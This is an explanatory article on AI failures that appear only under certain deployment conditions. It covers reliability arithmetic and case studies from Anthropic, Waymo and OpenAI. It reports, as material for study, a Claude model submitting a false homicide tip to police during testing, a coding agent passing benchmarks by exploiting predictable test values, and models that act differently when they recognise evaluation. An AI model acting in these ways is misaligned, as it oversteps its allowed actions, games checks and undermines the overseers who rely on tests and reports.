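# Detecting AI failures that appear only in particular deployment conditions

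## What an environment-specific failure is and why tests miss it

In an AI evaluation, a tester chooses the inputs, how to run the system on them, and a rule for judging the outputs. Once the system is deployed, users choose the inputs, and the other conditions depend on what else is happening at the time. Developers rely on evaluations when deciding whether to deploy a system, which works only to the extent that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. An environment-specific failure is one that is much more likely under some conditions of use than under the conditions tested. A system with such a failure can pass a careful evaluation and then fail for one hospital's patients, on one type of chip, or at the busiest hour of the day.

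According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how a system behaves in the real world, and testing before release cannot anticipate every way it may fail. Describing a particular failure more precisely requires some vocabulary, most of it from software reliability engineering.

### Failure, exposure, envelope and profile

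Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined a failure as a departure of a program's output from its requirements. The requirements included speed, so a correct answer that arrives too late on the stated hardware and under the stated load is a failure. The definition is broader for AI systems, especially agents, which are models that call software tools and act over many steps. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also count unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures, but they count it as a success when a system refers an unsupported conclusion to a person. The grader is the person, program or other model that labels each output as a failure or not.

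Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Musa and Ackerman measured it in processor time, because software can fail only when it runs. For AI, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggested calls to the algorithm or, for self-driving cars, miles. The choice of unit can greatly change the failure rate. If an agent makes one mistake in every hundred conversations of twenty replies each, its failure rate can be correctly reported as 1% of conversations or 0.05% of replies.

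The operating envelope is the stated range of users, inputs, tools, hardware, load and duration for which a system is meant to work. The operational profile, a term John Musa introduced, lists the conditions a system meets in use and, unlike the envelope, includes how often each occurs. Musa and Ackerman told testers to draw test cases in proportion to the profile, so that the failure rate in the test would match the rate in the field. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, think sampling in proportion to the profile matters more for AI than for ordinary software, where testers typically aim to cover the whole space of inputs evenly.

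The profile turns separate failure rates into one overall rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the sum for a program that always returns the same output for the same input. For a system with some randomness in it, the sum becomes

p = Σ P(x) · f(x),

where P(x) is the share of use that falls under condition x and f(x) is the chance of failure under that condition. Two customers with the same system can therefore have quite different reliability. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. By simple weighting, a customer whose work was nine-tenths the first kind would see about 87% correct answers, and a customer with the opposite mix about 59%.

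### Conditions that differ between test and use

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "model gap" for the difference between the conditions a tester assumes and real conditions. They write that the gap can come from assumptions about inputs, workloads, timing, resources, platforms and external services, among other things. For AI systems, these conditions fall roughly into five groups.

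**Inputs and users.** People differ in language, expertise and purpose, and even people with the same purpose word their requests differently. Small differences can matter. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues on LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, whose accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. This shows how much accuracy can vary, but only a usage profile can show how often users hit the bad formats.

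An agent depends on databases, websites and services that other people maintain, and these can change or fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that queries a flight database. If the database starts returning its fields in a different order, an agent that relies on their position will give the wrong departure time. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, made simulated services return errors or long delays at random, in up to 60% of calls. The agents' chance of succeeding at least once in three tries hardly changed, but their chance of succeeding all three times fell sharply. A tester who used only working tools, or who reported only the first measure, would have missed the drop.

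**Hardware and serving software.** An inference backend is the program that schedules requests to a model and runs the arithmetic on the chips. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) cite a measurement in which changing the backend moved a benchmark score by as much as 16.6 points, with the same model, prompts and hardware. Testers cannot avoid this problem by choosing the best backend, because no single backend is best for every model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), four different backends each had the best average rank for at least one model.

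Kasa and colleagues also trained 180 text classifiers and ran them on fixed texts while changing one serving setting at a time. Padded length, the number of blank tokens a server adds to make all the texts in a group equally long, had the largest effect. Changing it altered about 10% of the predicted labels, all in models built on GPT-2. In those models, the blanks go in front of the text and push every real word to a later position number, so the model in effect receives a different input. Changing padded length altered no labels in two newer pretrained models with other designs, so the 10% should not be read as typical of current systems. More generally, Kasa and colleagues distinguish settings that an operator fixes once, such as numerical precision, from settings that vary between requests, such as padded length. A tester can copy the fixed settings, but the varying ones depend on who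 else is using the service.

**Session length and idle time.** In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input to the next, and some agents also keep notes between sessions. A test made of single questions therefore misses failures that appear only after many turns. Test scripts that send messages without a pause can also miss bugs triggered by idle time, including one that reached users and occurred when a session was left idle for an hour.

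**Volume.** Heavy use can change what the system computes. The mechanism is set out in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company. A server processes simultaneous requests together in a batch, and the batch grows with the load. Chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on the size of the batch, and computers round after every addition, so the order affects the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. The discrepancies inside a language model are usually tiny, but one may tip the choice between two nearly tied words, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word. The same request can thus get one answer at noon and another at midnight. (A different answer need not be a worse one.)

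A second effect of volume is that rare failures happen more often in total. Zhao recounts a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of running. A single installation is unlikely ever to fail because of such a fault, but across 5,000 installations it causes about one failure a year.

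### Four ways to miss a failure

The simplest reason a test misses an environment-specific failure is that it doesn't include the condition that triggers the failure, and repeating the test doesn't help. Krentsel and colleagues describe a coding agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent made it six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test. But it regenerated the benchmark's values on the fly instead of storing them, which worked because those values were predictable. Real customers store arbitrary values, which none of the tests included. In other cases, the condition doesn't exist yet at the time of testing. A program may pass its tests and run properly for months, then fail when an update to the chip's driver reduces the memory available to it.

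A condition can also occur in a test but too rarely to produce a failure. The example below shows the arithmetic.

Sometimes the failure occurs during the test but the grader misses it. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) examined bug reports from users of ordinary desktop and web software. It found that 53% of the failures it classified were silent, meaning that the program carried on and nothing in its behaviour would have alerted a person who did not already know the right result. AI systems that write code have the same problem. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how a patch meant to close a security hole can pass all the existing tests and leave the hole open. Averages also hide failures, because a label that flips from right to wrong cancels one that flips from wrong to right. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a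 study of seven ways agents fail in production, in which no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of measurement while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test, a problem peculiar to AI. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Because of it, a tester could reproduce every input, tool and server setting and still miss a failure that appears only when the model does not think it is being tested.

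### A support agent that fails one request in 20,000

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that answers a million customer-support requests a day. One segment, billing questions about a discontinued plan, makes up 0.5% of requests. The agent fails on 1% of the requests in that segment and never fails outside it. These numbers are invented but plausible. By the formula above, the overall failure rate is 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

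Before release, the company tests the agent on 1,000 requests drawn at random from real traffic, as Musa and Ackerman would advise. The sample will contain about five requests from the bad segment, so the condition is very probably present. But each of those requests has only a 1% chance of failing, so usually all of them succeed. The chance of seeing no failures in the whole test is (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the testers instead draw 300 requests from the segment itself, the chance of seeing no failures drops to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

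| Requests examined | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 0.05 | 5% |
| 60,000 at random | 3 | 95% |
| 300 from the segment | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 (one day of use) | 50 | almost certain |

The random test was done competently and, as was likely, found no failures. Fifty customers a day will still encounter the failure, starting on the first day of release. The same agent would fail more often at a company where the segment made up 20% of traffic. The failure rate there would be 1 in 500, and a test of 1,000 random requests would find the fault 86% of the time.

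The random test needs about 60,000 requests to match the 300 targeted ones, so knowing which condition to test makes the test about 200 times smaller. That factor is one divided by the condition's share of traffic, so it grows as the condition gets rarer. The targeted test's 1% failure rate is 200 times the overall rate, but testers who know the share can recover the overall rate by multiplying by 0.005. Zhao points out that testers can oversample failure-prone cases and then reweight the results in this way.

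These figures assume a good grader. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the targeted test needs twice as many requests, about 600. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it does more damage to the random test, where the 1,000 requests would produce about ten false alarms and, 95% of the time, no real failures.

Testers don't know in advance which segment contains the failure. If they divide the traffic into 200 segments of equal size and test 300 requests from each, they need 60,000 requests, the same number as the random test, so testing by segment loses its advantage. In practice the problem is worse, because a failure may need a combination of conditions, such as a long session in one language on one type of chip, and the number of combinations grows far faster than any test budget. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the most informative regions of the envelope,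 which is sound advice if testers have some basis for guessing where those regions are.

Gazzola and colleagues' study of bug reports suggests that most such faults escape testing more because developers don't know which conditions trigger them than because they can't create those conditions. The researchers analysed 119 reports in detail and judged 83 of the faults (70%) inherently hard to find before release. Only two of the 83 needed circumstances that developers could not have reproduced in-house. The rest depended on undocumented conditions or, most often, on one combination among too many to try. For instance, OpenOffice garbled the text in brackets when a user set a paragraph in Verdana to bold italics. Among the hard faults for which the researchers could count the steps, 77% took no more than three user actions to trigger once the software was in the right state. The sample was small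 and covered desktop and web programs, so the proportions may not carry over to AI.

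## Failures that surfaced only after release

Gazzola and colleagues found that developers could have reproduced almost all of the triggering conditions in-house if they had known about them. AI companies have published accounts, called postmortems, of several of their own failures that fit the same pattern. A good postmortem gives the trigger, the mechanism, the checks that failed to catch the fault, and the time it took to find the cause.

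### Sessions left idle for an hour

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. It edits files, runs commands and writes out its reasoning. The reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model. Processing a long history takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers cache recently processed text for reuse in the next request. After a period of inactivity, the server deletes the cached text to make room for other users' text. A user who returns after that has to wait and pay for the server to process the whole history again.

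Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change, released on 26 March 2026, that was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour idle. The program was supposed to remove the old reasoning from the history once and then go back to keeping everything. Because of a bug, it removed all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

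Suppose a user asks the agent to repair a payment system, takes a 70-minute lunch break and then continues. In its first reply after lunch, the agent lacks the morning's reasoning, as the engineers intended. A few replies later, it has also lost the reasoning behind everything it has done since lunch. It can still see what it changed but not why, so it may repeat a search or undo a deliberate choice. A message sent while the agent was using a tool also counted as a new turn, and the agent then lost even its reasoning for the current task. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool, and others complained that their usage allowance was running out too fast. Anthropic believes the same bug caused the faster usage, because each deletion prevented the server from reusing the cached text.

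The faulty code had passed human and automated code review, unit tests (which check one piece of a program), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. To expose the bug, a test needed an idle period of over an hour followed by at least two turns, because the program behaved correctly on the first turn. Such a test isn't hard to write, since it can move the clock forward instead of waiting, but someone has to think of testing those conditions.

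Employees did not catch the bug in their own use, even though they leave sessions idle too, partly because many of them were running a version of Claude Code built for trying out new features. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to notice. One ran on Anthropic's servers and affected only internal users. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

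Users found the failure, but their reports were hard to interpret. Complaints had begun in early March, before the bug existed, because Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium on 4 March. Its tests had already shown that this change would slightly lower intelligence in exchange for much shorter waits, but the company misjudged which mattered more to users. It restored the old default on 7 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely with when people used the product and which features they relied on. Once engineers began investigating the idle-session bug, they needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it.

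Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug using the newer Claude Opus 4.7 but missed it using Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns a single bug that the engineers already knew about and Anthropic gave no figure for false alarms.

### A limit of 25 words

While investigating, Anthropic found another fault, which affected far more of its users' work. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so engineers added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The line told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no drop in performance on the chosen evaluations, and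 Anthropic released the change with the new model on 16 April.

Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations while deleting lines of the prompt one at a time, a method called ablation. In one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, four days after release.

The instruction applied in every session, so the failure did not depend on a rare condition. The first round of testing lacked the right tasks. Anthropic remarked that its model's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so a word limit would plausibly do the most harm on those problems, and evaluations with few of them would show little effect. The evidence for the drop is limited, because a company that runs many evaluations will sometimes see one fall by chance, and Anthropic published neither the name nor the size of this one. Chance is less likely,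 though, because both models scored lower.

### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic had received a similar run of complaints the summer before. That time the causes were in the servers and the software that runs the models on them. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and customers can reach the models directly through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025.

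The earliest began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 mistakenly went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

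Routing was also "sticky": after one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups probably went there too. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of at least one misrouted request, but would seldom have had more than two or three. With sticky routing, fewer users have problems, but those who do have them for a whole session. One programmer can therefore accurately report that Claude has become much worse while a colleague sees no change. Stickiness also weakens tests, because a thousand test requests sent in one session may all go to the same kind of server, and testers then learn little more about routing than they would from a single request.

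The platform customers used mattered even more. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service but stayed below 0.0004%, or one in 250,000, on Google's. A customer who tested Sonnet 4 through Google's cloud would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

In the formula for overall failure, these percentages correspond to P(x), the share of use that fell under the bad condition, and are not failure rates. Anthropic didn't publish f(x), the chance that a misrouted request got a bad answer, so outsiders can't calculate how many bad answers there were.

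The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected three models for between three and eight days, but it did not affect Amazon's or Google's customers. Engineers rolled the setting back on 2 September and then added a check for unexpected characters to their release process.

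The third bug had been present for longer, but an earlier repair had hidden it. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling code draws from the most likely ones. On TPUs, Anthropic found these with a faster, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. A fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results and drop the most probable token. For example, "Paris" might be missing from the candidates to follow "The capital of France is".

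Engineers had noticed tokens going missing in December 2024 and had added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a rounding mismatch. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to deal with the mismatch and removed the workaround. They thought they no longer needed it, but it had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method.

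That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so investigating the bug could make it disappear. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in the model Haiku 3.5. It was unable to reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there as a precaution.

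Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a worse model at busy times. The company denied it, and nothing in the technical account contradicts this. But a bug that depends on batch size can appear and disappear as traffic changes, so users who noticed a pattern by time of day could have been seeing the effects of a bug rather than deliberate cost-cutting.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong token in the middle of an answer may leave the final score unchanged. The company also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which implies that earlier evaluations could bypass the faulty routing. Privacy controls protect users by limiting engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't reported as feedback, but they also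 kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic also had no good way to match complaints with recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, the link wasn't obvious.

Engineers released a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared, and finished deploying it everywhere on 18 September. In a status notice from early September, reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), Anthropic described a problem with Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as resolved. On 12 September, engineers were still rolling back the sampling code for another model, Opus 3.

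InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests and by Anthropic's plan to rely on more evaluations instead. His criticism is fair, because the list of most likely tokens has a correct answer, and a program can compare the approximate list with the exact one at many batch sizes without any benchmark. But since the fault depended on the surrounding operations, a test of the approximate method alone might well have passed. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

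### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its software treats such a junction as a four-way stop and occasionally asks a person at a remote centre to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step early in its deployment as a precaution, and it had worked in smaller outages.

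A precaution can work in a small outage and fail in a large one, as this invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every 200 minutes. A team that can answer 20 requests a minute then receives only five. If a small outage makes 300 of the cars send requests six times as often, the total rises to 12.5 a minute, which the team can still handle. If the outage affects all 1,000 cars, requests rise to 30 a minute and a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then about 333 cars, a third of the fleet, are stopped in the road, each waiting about 17 minutes for an answer.

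This is a failure of the fleet and its operators together, and it occurs only when many cars need help at the same moment. No test of a single car could reveal it, because each car does what its designers intended, and neither would a trial of ten cars in a complete blackout. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

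The consequences were more serious than Waymo's December account suggests. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, of a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and in at least 63 cases people had to retrieve them by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City officials complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to them.

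Waymo told the hearing that a surge in requests for remote help had slowed its responses. Lost cell service may have contributed too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks, and a car without a signal can't reach an operator even when one is free. An outsider would need to know how long cars waited and how many operators were on duty to separate the two causes. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, the ratio of remote operators to cars, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

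The failure was obvious immediately because the cars were stopped in the street, and Waymo suspended the service that day. It has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, trained more of its emergency hotline staff, and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. These measures respond to the outage, but Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and phone signals and block roads all at once, and a power cut alone doesn't test how the cars would handle that combination.

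### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people in crisis to professional help. In August 2025, after cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

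The trigger is therefore the length of the conversation. OpenAI gave no detailed mechanism, rate, or number of messages at which the weakening begins, and said only that it had learned of the problem "over time". Controlled experiments on long conversations, described in a later section, are better evidence about how length affects models. OpenAI's statement is still useful because the company can see how people use ChatGPT, and it confirmed that the problem occurs outside the laboratory.

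OpenAI has since changed both the product and its tests. A week after the statement, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that a later model update produced 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. In February 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work* described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. If these were new, earlier tests probably covered long conversations poorly.

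A warning sign and the dangerous request may also appear in different conversations. OpenAI therefore built "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk and that ChatGPT consults for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in difficult simulated cases, safe responses in long single conversations improved after a set of updates by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains with the default model at the time were 39% and 52%, respectively.

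These figures don't show how often the safeguards still fail, because OpenAI didn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, leaving one failure in ten, or from 20% to 30%, leaving seven in ten. Because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, neither failure rate would equal the rate in ordinary use.

### A false tip to the police

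Another failure occurred on a real website while Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already on the market. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, filled in the tip form as though it were a possible witness, and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

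Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in early October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about it until then. They found the message in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. They called the delay unacceptable.

The case is one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and the company judged that those it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's new tools blocked all the described cases when engineers tried them. That is a minimum requirement, since the engineers knew about those cases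 when they built the tools, and the next unwanted action may look different.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Why testing missed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Idle-session bug | Condition absent: no test covered it, and internal versions often suppressed it | 15 days to fix |
| 25-word limit | Condition absent: first evaluations lacked the affected tasks | 4 days to removal |
| Misrouted requests | Rare at first, then unnoticed by insensitive evaluations | 30 days to first fix |
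| Corrupted output | Failure unnoticed by evaluations | 8 days to fix |
| Compiler bug | Intermittent, and unnoticed by evaluations | About 9 days to rollback for Haiku 3.5 |
| Waymo power cut | Condition absent: earlier outages were smaller | Same day |
| Long conversations | Condition probably absent or too rare | Not disclosed |
| False police tip | Failure unnoticed: nobody spotted the action | 72 days to discovery |

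The causes listed in the table are less certain than they appear, especially for OpenAI, which didn't explain what its earlier tests contained. Even so, how long a failure took to discover had little to do with how much harm it did. Waymo's cars obstructed an ambulance, and this was widely known within hours, while the false tip did almost no harm and went unnoticed for ten weeks. The speed of discovery depended mainly on whether the people affected could see that something was wrong and had a way to report it.

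No company blamed evaluation awareness, the remaining way for a test to miss a failure. This is only weak evidence that it played no part. Testing and deployment always differ in many ways, so when a model behaves well in testing and badly in deployment, engineers can usually find a more ordinary explanation. To show that the model had recognised the test, they would need an experiment that changed only the signs of being tested.

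### What case reports leave out

A case report can prove that a failure is possible and often explain what caused it. It usually can't show how common the failure is, because it rarely includes how often the system ran under the conditions that trigger it. Anthropic, for example, didn't publish how many sessions its idle-session bug affected. Waymo reported 7,000 successful crossings and the county reported 1,500 stalled cars, but these figures can't be combined into a failure rate, because one car may cross dozens of junctions and some cars stalled elsewhere.

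Complaint counts don't show how common a failure is, because most people who encounter one don't report it and nobody knows what share do. Twenty complaints from a million sessions could mean 20 failures, all of them reported, or 20,000 failures, with one in a thousand reported. The failure rate would be 0.002% in the first case and 2% in the second. A rise in complaints can show that something has changed, as it did at Anthropic on 29 August, but publicity alone can also cause a rise.

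The published cases are a biased sample. They come from companies that investigated a problem, found a cause and chose to publish it. A company with many postmortems may therefore have worse systems than its rivals, or it may be more open. Incident databases cover many companies but have much of the same bias. Most explanations of what went wrong come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can rarely check them.

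The cases above don't include failures that nobody noticed. Each left some visible trace, such as Chinese characters in an English sentence, a car stopped at a junction, or an agent that forgot what it was doing, but a plausible wrong answer leaves none. Over half of the failures that Gazzola and colleagues classified were silent in this way, even though somebody had eventually noticed and reported them. The tip in Philadelphia became public only because Anthropic went back through its own logs. Otherwise, the message would still be in a spam folder, and nobody would know that a machine had written it.

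## What a small test can say about a rare failure

A case report describes a failure but rarely includes how much use preceded it. Testers usually know how many cases they ran before release, but they may not have seen any failures. A test with no failures rules out high failure rates but not low ones, and a short calculation gives the boundary between them.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and testers draw n cases independently from real use. The chance that every case succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

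(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 1,000 cases can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.3% or more, at most about 5% of such tests would find no failures.

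This bound still allows many failures when deployment is much larger than the test. At the bound, N cases in use produce about 3N/n failures, so a clean test of 1,000 requests is consistent with 3,000 failures a day at a service that handles a million requests a day. The support agent that fails one request in 20,000 would usually pass this test. To lower the bound to three failures a day, the company would have to test a million requests without a failure. Replaying past conversations with a new model, discussed in a later section, has the same limit. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

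*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

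Even that figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance, so a good system would often fail. A developer could instead estimate the death rate by counting deaths, but it would need about 96 of them to get within 20% of the true value. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

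More common failures are easier to bound. Reported injuries occur about 70 times as often as deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to bound their rate. But the test miles always have to resemble the miles that customers will drive. Driving only on ordinary days would not have shown how Waymo's fleet would cope with a blackout across a third of a city. The software also has to stay the same, because a developer that updates it during the 12.5 years is no longer testing the same system.

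### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Designers of aircraft controls have a stricter target, often less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the usual ways around this problem do not work.

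One way to estimate a very low failure rate is to record the times between failures while engineers fix bugs, fit a curve to the improvement, and extrapolate it. But as the program improves, failures become so rare that collecting more points for the curve takes too long. Another way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, let the versions vote, and calculate how often they should fail together from their individual failure rates. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But confirming that independence requires checking for joint failures at this low rate, which takes as much testing as checking the whole system.

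The same trap awaits an AI developer who puts a monitor behind a model. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of the dangerous answers in its own test set. Multiplying gives one missed answer in ten million requests. But if the odd prompts that confuse the model also tend to confuse the monitor, so that it misses one in ten of those answers, the true figure is one in 100,000. (These numbers are invented.)

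Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should believe after t hours without a failure. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, the chance of surviving a further s hours works out as

t / (t + s).

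A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of running for another billion. Trusting it for a billion hours requires strong reasons from before the test, such as a very simple design or a mathematical proof, and we rarely have such reasons for a large neural network.

Testing is still worthwhile. Running a language model is much cheaper than driving a car, and a million test requests without a failure would put an upper bound of about one in 330,000 on the failure rate. That bound is useful for errors that annoy customers, but it is not enough if a single failure would be a disaster and the system will handle billions of requests.

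### How much of real use the test missed

Testers may also want to know how much of real use consists of kinds of case missing from their test. They can estimate this from the test cases alone, using a method now known as the Good–Turing estimate. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma cipher, and I. J. Good first published it in 1953.

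If testers sort n cases into kinds and f₁ of those kinds occur exactly once, the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is about f₁/n. This is because the next case from real use is in almost the same position as the last of the n cases after shuffling. That last case is of a new kind only if its kind occurs once in the whole set, and the chance of that is f₁/n.

Suppose a company classifies 1,000 support requests by topic, language and the tool the agent used. It finds 200 kinds, 40 of which occur once. The estimated share of requests that are of untested kinds is 40 divided by the 1,000 requests (not by the 200 kinds), or 4%. At a million requests a day, that would be about 40,000 requests.

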